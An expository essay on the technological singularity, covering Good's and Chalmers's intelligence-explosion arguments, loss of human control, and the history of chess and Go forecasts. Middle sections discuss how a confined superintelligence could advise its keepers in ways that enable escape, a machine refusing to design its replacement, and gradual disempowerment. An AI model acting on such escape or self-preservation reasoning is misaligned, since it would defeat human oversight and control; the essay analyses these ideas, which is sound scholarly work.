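# The technological singularity as a forecast: what it claims and how far dates for artificial general intelligence can be believed

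## 1951 to 1993: what the singularity claim says about machines and human control

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which machines change the world too fast for people to foresee or control the result. The usual proposed cause is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn, and their ability rapidly rises beyond the human level. A handful of mathematicians worked out the main ideas between 1951 and 1993, and people have been predicting dates for the singularity for almost as long.

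The singularity hypothesis is that machine ability will rise rapidly past human ability and that people will then no longer control events. The claim about growth and the claim about control rest on different arguments, and it is possible to accept either and reject the other.

Most of the dates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most or all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Forecasters differ on how well it must perform, and one who requires only average human ability will usually name an earlier year than one who requires the ability of the best experts. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than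 the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. A careful timeline spreads probability over many dates, for example a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2045, 80 percent by 2100, and the remaining 20 percent for later or never. The median date is the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50 percent. It is easily misread as a prediction that the milestone will arrive in that year. A forecaster with a median of 2045 should not be very surprised if the milestone arrives in 2032 or still hasn't arrived by 2080.

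### What a date can refer to

A forecaster also needs to specify what event a date refers to. It may be the point when a system can first do the work, perhaps in only one laboratory and at great expense. It may be when firms, governments and households widely rely on such systems for ordinary business. Or it may be when a social effect occurs, such as mass unemployment or a transfer of power away from people.

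These can happen years apart. A laboratory might have a machine that outdoes every engineer at chip design long before chipmakers reorganise their factories around it, and employment figures might take longer still to change. The social effect can also come first. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, whether or not one arrives. A forecast that gives a year without specifying the event it predicts is therefore hard to score, because it could be right about a machine in a laboratory and still look wrong to anyone judging by daily life.

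### From Turing's radio talk to Vinge's essay

The claim that machines would take control came before the growth argument that people now attach to it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Alan Turing (1951) expected that if machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes Turing's conclusion that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing referred his audience to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, where the same fear appears.

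In Turing's remark, machines overtake humans by learning and talking, and they do not need to design their successors. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes another remark, in which he called the danger remote but not astronomically remote, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion in an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving in the ordinary way, as 1/x does at zero. Near an essential singularity, the function does not settle towards any value, finite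 or infinite. Ulam did not explain whether he and von Neumann meant the term in this technical sense.

This is weak evidence for what von Neumann believed. It is a one-sentence paraphrase, written after his death, and it does not separate his part of the conversation from Ulam's. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft of the article in haste to meet a deadline, though there would be time for changes. The paraphrase also does not mention thinking machines. It comes directly after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science, and it is about technology and "the mode of human life" in general.

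I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the mechanism, which Muehlhauser's timeline dates to a 1959 report. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could then probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than it ever had, and medicine would make giant strides every month.

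Good accepted that an intelligence explosion might not happen. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with computers that retrieve information, translate languages and write uninspired poetry at great speed. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. If one did, he hoped for an explosion through specially bred human geniuses, who might then find a way past the ceiling.

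Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) brought these ideas together and popularized the term "singularity", which he had introduced in a 1983 opinion article. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, wrote the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed four possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He predicted that once such intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include the creation of still greater intelligence in even less time. Vinge compared this change with the rise of humans among the animals, since people can test inventions in their heads thousands of times faster than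 natural selection can test them in the world.

Vinge called this a singularity because it is the point where "our models must be discarded". He thought science fiction writers had already met it as an opaque wall across the future they were trying to describe. Judging from Ulam's sentence, Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

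So the word covers several ideas. Chalmers borrows a classification from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguished three schools. Yudkowsky associated the "accelerating change" school with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The "event horizon" school follows Vinge and stresses unpredictability, and the "intelligence explosion" school follows Good. Ulam's sentence fits best with accelerating change. Only Good's version includes an argument that can be set out in steps and tested for gaps.

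### Good's argument, step by step

Good gave the argument its standard form in 1965, in an article called "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Vinge and Chalmers both quote the passage. It runs like this:

1. Suppose there is an ultraintelligent machine, one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
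3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and the process repeats. An intelligence explosion follows, and it leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 needs more support, because a machine might be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers argues that a machine more intelligent than people can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. As it stands, this argument covers only the first machine, because people didn't design the later ones. For every later machine, we have to assume that a gain in intelligence brings enough of a gain in design ability for it to design a more intelligent successor.

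Good's argument also begins by assuming a machine that is already superintelligent, and most of the difficulty of building AI comes before that point.

### Which premises carry the weight

Chalmers restated the argument in more steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step they reject. He argues that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades.

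Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately keeps the definition this narrow because the conclusion would be true almost by definition if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity.

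Chalmers offers two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so people, who can plan, ought to be able to do it faster. He defines intelligence here as behaviour, which sets aside whether such a machine would be conscious. The evolutionary argument is the weaker one. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may arise very rarely in the universe, and that any beings who ask how easily it evolves must come from a planet where it did. Its evolution on Earth is therefore poor evidence that it is easy to produce. Chalmers accepted enough of this to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

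The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Ordinary programming and machine learning look extendible, because people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm.

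The most demanding step in the argument is the one from AI+ to AI++. It assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He states this formally without using the word "intelligence". G(x) is the amount of some capacity, such as programming ability, that a system x has, and G′(x) is the highest level of G that x could give to a system it creates. For an explosion to happen, people must be able to build a system with more G than they have themselves (G′ > G for humans). From there on, whenever system a has more G than system b, the ratio G′(a)/G′(b) must be at least as great as G(a)/G(b).

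If the first machine has δ times as much G as people, where δ is greater than 1, the thesis implies that the next has at least δ² times as much, and the nth at least δⁿ. If each generation gains 10 percent, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, so the thesis only has to hold for about that many generations to produce one.

If it fails, improvement can level off. Chalmers considers a line of machines in which a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The line could continue forever without rising more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Good's four steps would look just as persuasive in that case. Only measurement can show which case real AI research resembles.

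The word "intelligence" is another weakness in the argument. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. The conclusion is interesting only if the measure tracks something people care about, and the same is true of his version with G. An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if skill at medicine, diplomacy or war did not rise with it, and Chalmers says that how closely such abilities go together in machines is a substantive open question.

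A journal later collected 26 responses, which Chalmers sorted in *The Singularity: A Reply*. About four endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven or so leaned towards it or discussed it with sympathy, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were outright sceptical. Only three of the outright sceptics addressed his arguments in detail. One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because a machine counts as the next in line only if it beats its maker by at least a fixed margin. The answer is correct, but McDermott's objection can be restated as a doubt about whether there will always be a next machine.

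Igor Aleksander, also an AI researcher, argued that the state of existing AI showed human-level machines to be far off. Chalmers replied that this might be evidence against AI arriving within years, and perhaps within decades, but was little evidence against it arriving within centuries. He thus protected his argument by giving up the short timescale that makes most singularity forecasts striking.

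Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to a singularity were motivational: people might decide against building such machines, or the machines might decide against building successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the United States military academy at West Point, their consensus was that the government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Vinge had reasoned the same way, writing that every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else makes it. This is a serious argument when rivals cannot check on each other, but it is much weaker when they could agree on a limit and verify it, a case that neither Vinge nor the West Point group considered at length.

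### Why an explosion need not end human control

Good's best-known phrase is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. The same sentence adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Vinge quotes in full. Chalmers and the selection of Good's sayings at organism.earth both end the quotation just before this condition, which makes the sentence read as a promise.

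With that condition, the safety plan is rather odd, because people are to learn how to control the machine by asking it, which works only if it already tends to answer honestly. Good had seen the issue by 1959, when he wrote in a report that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In his 1962 essay he wanted there eventually to be a single machine under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. He also foresaw that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead.

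Vinge did not believe that a machine of the kind Good described would be docile. He wrote that it would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He expected the human era to end shortly after the machine arrived, meaning that people would no longer determine what happens. He regarded physical extinction as one of several possibilities, and perhaps not the most frightening.

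Vinge also gave an argument for this, in addition to the analogy. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and using only their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that also made escape possible. He thought building rules of conduct into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than a machine without them, and competition would favour the more capable machine.

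Chalmers reached a similar view of confinement. A machine from which no information escapes is useless to its owners, but once they look at its output, it can influence them. He thought it almost certainly impossible to hold a superintelligence that tried to escape. He was more hopeful about the early stages, when observers might study machines of roughly human ability inside a simulated world before deciding whether to go further.

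Vinge's case is about what very capable machines could do if they worked against their keepers, but neither it nor the speed of the explosion shows that they would. People would lose control only if the machines pursued ends that conflict with human ones and people could not stop or correct them. Growth in ability makes the second condition more likely but does not settle what ends the machines would pursue. Chalmers connects that question to an old philosophical dispute. David Hume held that any degree of rationality can go with any values. If he was right, a superintelligence might want anything, including what its makers want. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral, and on his view an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of morality with it. Chalmers leans towards Hume. He adds that disaster does not require hostility, because people would have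 little reason to expect to survive a powerful system that values scientific progress and is merely neutral about human existence.

Speed affects control more modestly, by determining how long people have to examine one generation of machines before the next arrives. For that reason, Chalmers suggests giving early systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation and choose whether to continue. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and does not claim it is foolproof. But it is a coherent possibility, so the growth claim can be true even if the control claim is false.

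### How control could slip away without an explosion

The control claim can also be true if the growth claim is false. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence through a long series of ordinary improvements in AI, without a sudden jump in ability or a machine seizing power.

The argument is that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. A state funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content, whatever its rulers think of them. As AI takes over labour and thinking, it weakens the explicit controls and removes the systems' dependence on people.

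Each institution can do this for sensible reasons. Firms replace workers, and later managers, because the machines are cheaper or better. AI systems come to produce much of what people read and watch, which shapes what they want. Governments hand administration to software that is more effective than officials but leaves citizens less to decide. The losses reinforce one another, since money buys political and cultural influence, which in turn determines who gets the money. In the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, people eventually cannot regain their influence.

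This process does not require superintelligence, machines with ambitions of their own, or the proportionality thesis. It would continue even if AI research hit diminishing returns soon after AI matched human workers. However, it has no single moment that a forecast could date, and the forecast would be of an effect on society, which may come many years after the relevant capability.

Jedlička mainly objects that the story leaves out resistance. In it, each loss of influence makes the next one easier, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička finds the same fault in a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. People who lose work or status usually notice, and they organise, form parties, press for laws and sometimes break things. Any of this could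 slow the process, reverse it, or turn it into an open conflict that no gradual scenario describes.

The objection is stronger against a smooth decline than against the mechanism. People with jobs can apply pressure by withholding their work, which people without jobs cannot do, so resistance is strongest early on and may come too late to work. Jedlička does not try to show that it would come in time, and describes the paper's historical comparisons as mainly heuristic. The point also applies to Good's intelligence explosion, since organised opposition is one of the motivational defeaters that Chalmers thought most likely to block a singularity.

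### An order of events with no date

Good and Chalmers describe a sequence in which human-level machines come before superhuman ones, superhuman ones lead to much greater ones, and, if the proportionality thesis holds, later steps go faster than earlier ones. Their premises give no year for the first step, so no date follows from them. Chalmers has to stipulate his "within centuries", and says that the precise values are not too important.

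The dates in the early literature therefore did not come from the argument itself. Good's 1962 essay gives the date 1978, "for what it is worth", without deriving it. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which implies a median date no later than 2000. That no one did counts against Good's estimate of how hard the first machine would be to build, but not against the four steps of his argument.

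Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been promising intelligent machines "within thirty years" for about thirty years, so he gave calendar dates. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He attached no probabilities to this range, so it has no median date. The range applies only to the arrival of that capability. He expected its effect, the end of the human era, to come "shortly after", but gave no date for it.

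He based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same as his range. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which would put the machines of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude behind the brain instead of three. Vinge allowed that in that case there might never be a singularity. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would enjoy a golden age, but progress would end.

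Chalmers accepted the sequence but rejected this way of dating it. In 2010 he thought that the bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so the hardware curve was a poor guide. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, and put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. Vinge would have been surprised if it had not arrived by 2031. The two agreed about what follows once such machines exist, but differed over whether the growth of computing power shows when the programs will be ready, a question Good's argument does not address.

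## 1957 to 2016: predictions about chess and Go

Chess and Go are good tests of AI forecasts because a match against the human champion shows fairly clearly whether a machine can win. From 1957 onwards, researchers, players and critics predicted when a machine would beat the champions, or said that none ever would. The two games are also relevant to the disagreement between Vinge and Chalmers over hardware. A method that programmers had understood since the 1970s beat the chess champion once computers became fast enough. The same method failed in Go, where the top players lost only after researchers found a different one.

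### Chess forecasts from 1957 to 1978

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture, written with his fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell, to operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve business and military decisions. He made four predictions for the next ten years, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). The best known is that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem, a computer to write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

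He admitted that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few". One computer played a fair game of checkers, and several others could play chess at a basic level. He was confident because he and Newell believed that people solve messy problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and that programmers could give the same heuristics to a machine. Their chess program, written with Cliff Shaw, followed this plan. It was meant to imitate the play of human grandmasters, according to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, and needed more than an hour for each move.

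Simon also told his audience that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no year. In a 1965 book on automation, he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. This is an early forecast of AGI with a very high threshold, since "any work" includes manual labour. No machine had met that threshold by 1985 or by December 2026.

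Simon stood by his 1957 predictions. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked him for a citation, he replied by email (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998) that he regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. That is a fair verdict on chess if the timing is ignored, but the prediction took forty years to come true instead of the ten he had given it.

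Chess players disagreed about how well computers could play. In *Chess and Computers*, the chess historian Edward Winter reprints a report of a Moscow television discussion in 1963. The grandmaster Yuri Averbakh thought that in about 35 years a machine could compete with masters and even grandmasters. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, compared chess with music and said a machine could not play it better than a man. In the same year I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg wrote that humans would probably keep the title "for centuries to come", unless someone built a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Computers that fast were built within decades. In 1968 Bobby Fischer said he thought a computer could eventually become champion and hoped it would not happen in his lifetime. He died in 2008, after a computer had beaten the world champion.

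The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of the optimists, whom he attacked in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", and later in the book *What Computers Can't Do*. Popular accounts credit him with a bold forecast. According to *MacHack Attack*, a history on the website chess.com, he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old. His book supports a milder claim about the programs of the day. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) reports that Dreyfus wrote in the book that a program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and that in 1965 still no program could beat an amateur.

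In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). AI researchers enjoyed this very much, but the game is poor evidence about the limits of chess programs because Dreyfus was a weak player. He called himself a rank amateur, and according to the anthropology blog CASTAC, Greenblatt later said Dreyfus wasn't particularly good. The game did show that the situation Dreyfus described in 1965 had changed within about two years.

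A year later David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how Levy offered to bet £500 that this would not happen, and how their host Donald Michie, also an AI researcher, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Others joined later and raised the stakes to £1,250. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto, 4½ to 1½.

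Levy's record shows that it is easier to forecast a few years ahead than to rule something out. In 1973 he wrote that he would win the bet, and would still win if it ran for another ten years. Both predictions were right, though the second only narrowly, since the program Deep Thought beat him in 1989. In the same passage he speculated that the idea of an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction. He began to doubt this in 1978, when Chess 4.7 won a game against him, and said afterwards that nothing would surprise him very much any more.

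### Chess forecasts from 1979 to 1997

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book on minds and formal systems, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Some programs might beat everyone, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", with moods like a person's, and might decline a game because they would rather discuss poetry. He gave no date for when such programs might appear.

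Chess programmers did better on the date. During the 1982 North American Computer Chess Championship, Monroe Newborn thought a program might be champion within five years. Mike Valvo, a chess master, said ten, and the programmers Dan and Kathe Spracklen said fifteen, which was exactly right. Ken Thompson, whose machine Belle was among the strongest in the world, expected it to take more than twenty years, and a few others said it would never happen. The most common prediction was by 2000 or shortly after, but according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a computing conference two years later could not agree whether it would happen at all.

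Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985, kept raising his estimate of how well machines could play. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues recall in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) that a journalist asked him in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he answered. Ten months later Deep Thought, which they had built as graduate students, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. In 1989 Kasparov told a French magazine that no machine would ever beat him. That October he won two exhibition games against Deep Thought and predicted that machines would beat strong grandmasters in two or three years (The Harvard Crimson, *Chess Champ Mates Computer*, 1989). By 1990 he conceded that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!"

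Kasparov made the exception because he thought the very best players could prepare for a machine and exploit its particular weaknesses. In February 1996 he did so against Deep Blue, IBM's successor to Deep Thought. He lost the first game, then changed his style of play and won the match 4–2. Before the match, Levy had said he would stake his life on Kasparov being able to win 6–0. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½.

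Two forecasts from 1990 came close. The inventor Ray Kurzweil named 1998, a year too late. Hsu and colleagues thought their next machine might beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992", five years too early. They had measured how playing strength depended on search depth, so they could extrapolate from data instead of relying on intuition.

### How Deep Blue played

A chess program of this type starts from the position on the board and lists every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on, building a branching tree of possible games. After a certain number of plies (a ply is one move by one player), the program stops and scores each final position, giving higher scores to positions that are better for it. It then works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for itself.

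Suppose the machine is comparing moves A and B. After A, the opponent's best reply leaves a score of +0.5. After B, one reply leaves +3 and another leaves −1. The opponent would choose the second, so B scores −1 and the machine plays A. Once the machine has found the reply worth −1, it can skip all other replies to B, because B is already worse than A. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. Hsu and colleagues put the typical number of legal moves at 38, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by 38, or by only about six with good pruning. For a search of 12 plies, that cuts roughly nine billion billion positions to about two billion.

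*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) is the designers' account of the finished machine. It had 30 general-purpose processors, which searched the upper part of the tree, and 480 special chess chips, which searched the last few plies and scored the positions. The usual figure of 200 million positions a second is about right for quiet positions, but the average over the longer searches of the 1997 match was 126 million. In three minutes the machine could search every line of play to about 12 plies, and it followed some much further.

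Those deeper lines matter because a program that always stops at a fixed depth can stop in the middle of an exchange. It may then count the knight it has just captured but not the queen it is about to lose. Deep Blue therefore kept searching through captures until the position settled, and it searched further where a player had few reasonable replies.

Deep Blue's scoring function had over 8,000 features, such as piece value and placement, king safety and pawn structure. People wrote these features and adjusted their weights with advice from grandmasters. After its 1996 defeat, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of its time improving the scoring. Journalistic accounts that credit the win to speed, such as *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, leave out this work. Speed still made simple scoring workable. Hsu wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that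 the scoring function probably judged a single position no better than a middling amateur would. In *A Gamut of Games*, Jonathan Schaeffer (2001) estimated that a human examines about two positions a second.

### Why both camps were wrong about chess

According to Hsu, early chess programmers belonged to two camps. The emulation camp, which included Newell and Simon, wanted programs to examine only the moves a human player would consider. The engineering camp wanted to rely on the computer's ability to calculate. Emulation dominated until the 1970s, but no emulation program played better than a typical keen tournament player. Then programmers at Northwestern University switched to examining every move, and found that moving their program to a faster computer was enough to make it much stronger.

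Simon and Newell in 1957 and Hofstadter in 1979 both assumed that a machine would need something like human reasoning to play the best chess. Simon and Newell thought such reasoning was nearly within reach, so they expected a machine champion soon. Hofstadter thought it was inseparable from general intelligence, so he expected that no machine that could only play chess would become champion. Deep Blue won without such reasoning, which showed that the assumption was false and that the predictions based on it were wrong.

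In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two Kasparov matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer questions as basic as what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis thought that Hofstadter had nevertheless been right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Kasparov's loss in 1997 removed that evidence, but the more general point still held: a system able to reason about its own situation can do many things that Deep Blue could not.

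Deep Blue is also mixed evidence on Dreyfus's criticism. He had argued that human skill depends on intuition that nobody can write down as rules, and Deep Blue's builders agreed. When John Horgan (1996) interviewed them after the first match for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Joseph Hoane said that techniques for mimicking human judgment had "failed miserably". Dreyfus was right about how hard it was to mimic human judgment, but if he meant his criticism as a limit on how well machines could play, he underestimated how well they could play by other methods.

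The same interview helps to explain why Simon's date was far too early. Murray Campbell remarked that nobody in the mid-1950s would have guessed that a machine would need to examine 100 million positions a second to play close to the champion's level. Anyone who expected a program to pick out the few good moves, as a person does, had no reason to think it would need so much computing, and so would expect it to succeed much sooner.

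By 1990 the engineers knew their method and could estimate how much a faster machine would improve. Each extra ply had added about 200 rating points and required searching about six times as many positions. If that trend continued, a machine a thousand times faster than Deep Thought would search almost four plies deeper and gain nearly 800 points, putting it about 500 points above Kasparov's record rating. Deep Blue was late and slower than planned. Its first chips arrived only in September 1995, and the 1997 version searched about an eighth of the billion positions a second the engineers had hoped for.

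The trend may also have weakened near the top. At the speed Deep Blue actually reached, the same arithmetic gives it a rating roughly 270 points above Kasparov's, and a player with that lead should score about four points out of five. Deep Blue scored 3½ out of six. Six games are too few to settle the matter, but the score fits an even contest better than a one-sided one, and programs did not dominate immediately. Three matches between top players and programs in 2002 and 2003 ended in draws. In 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Anyone who takes "better than the champion" to mean reliably better might date the event to 2006.

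### Go from 1997 to 2016

After 1997 many critics pointed to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. A player typically has about 200 possible moves, compared with 35 in chess. Two months after Deep Blue's victory, *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997) reported that a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go, even with pruning. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer".

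Go positions were also harder to evaluate than chess positions. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go, a large group of stones may be "alive", meaning the opponent can never capture it, or already "dead", and a single stone can decide which. Strong players can tell from experience but often can't explain how. David Fotland, who wrote one of the best programs of the time, had given it about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, which it used to choose five or ten moves to consider. According to Hut, a reasonably intelligent beginner could still beat every existing program after a few months of practice.

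Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". Hsu disagreed, and in *Cracking Go* he predicted that brute force could produce a world-champion-level machine within ten years. He estimated that better pruning, and hardware up to a million times as fast as Deep Blue, would be enough to search Go as thoroughly as Deep Blue had searched chess. ChessBase's *Forget chess* agreed with Hsu, arguing that chess had gone through exactly this process.

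The next advance was a different kind of search, which the French programmer Rémi Coulom used in his 2006 program Crazy Stone. The program didn't need a good scoring function. It judged a move by playing many partly random games from that point to the end and counting how many it won, then spent more time on the moves that were doing well. Coulom named this method Monte Carlo tree search, and other programmers quickly adopted it. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat a professional who had given it a four-stone head start. When a reporter asked Coulom in 2014 how long it would take a machine to win without a head start, he said "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions.

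In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by the London company Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0. The company announced the result in January 2016, and Google reported in *AlphaGo* (2016) that experts had expected such a win to take at least another decade. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the era, 4–1.

AlphaGo kept Coulom's search but guided it with neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure gradually changes to improve the output. DeepMind trained one network on some 30 million positions from games between strong human players to suggest moves worth considering. It improved this network by having it play against versions of itself, then used games of this kind to train a second network to estimate, from the position alone, which side would win. During a real game, the search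 explored mainly the suggested moves. It scored the resulting positions by combining the second network's estimates with the results of quick trial games played to the end.

The two networks did what Fotland had tried to do by hand. Deep Thought had already used some learning to score positions. It adjusted the weights of about 120 features by comparing its choices with those in 900 master games, but people had chosen those features. AlphaGo's networks learned most of their features, including patterns that good players recognise but can't describe, so the program could search far fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

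### How large the errors were, and what kind

The table lists the main forecasts by the direction of their error. "Too early" means the forecaster expected the event earlier than it happened. A forecast of "never" has no date to compare, so the last column gives the years until a machine proved it wrong.

| Direction | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too early | Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years |
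| Too early | Simon, 1965: any human work by 1985 | Not by December 2026 | At least 41 years |
| Too early | McCarthy and Michie, 1968: a program beats Levy by 1978 | 1989 | 11 years |
| Too early | Hsu and colleagues, 1990: Kasparov loses, perhaps in 1992 | 1997 | 5 years |
| Too late | Kasparov, 1988: no grandmaster loses before 2000 | 1988 | About 12 years |
| Too late | Kurzweil, 1990: chess champion in 1998 | 1997 | 1 year |
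| Too late | Hut, 1997: Go in perhaps 100 years | 2016 | About 81 years |
| Too late | Coulom, 2014: Go in maybe ten years | 2016 | About 8 years |
| "Never" | Levy, 1973: an electronic champion is science fiction | 1997 | Wrong after 24 years |
| "Never" | Hofstadter, 1979: no champion that only plays chess | 1997 | Wrong after 18 years |
| "Never" | Kasparov, 1989: no machine will beat him | 1996 (a game), 1997 (the match) | Wrong after 7 to 8 years |

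These forecasts are famous, and people tend to remember the ones that failed badly. The programmers at the 1982 tournament are probably a fairer sample of informed opinion, and their most common answer was wrong by only a few years.

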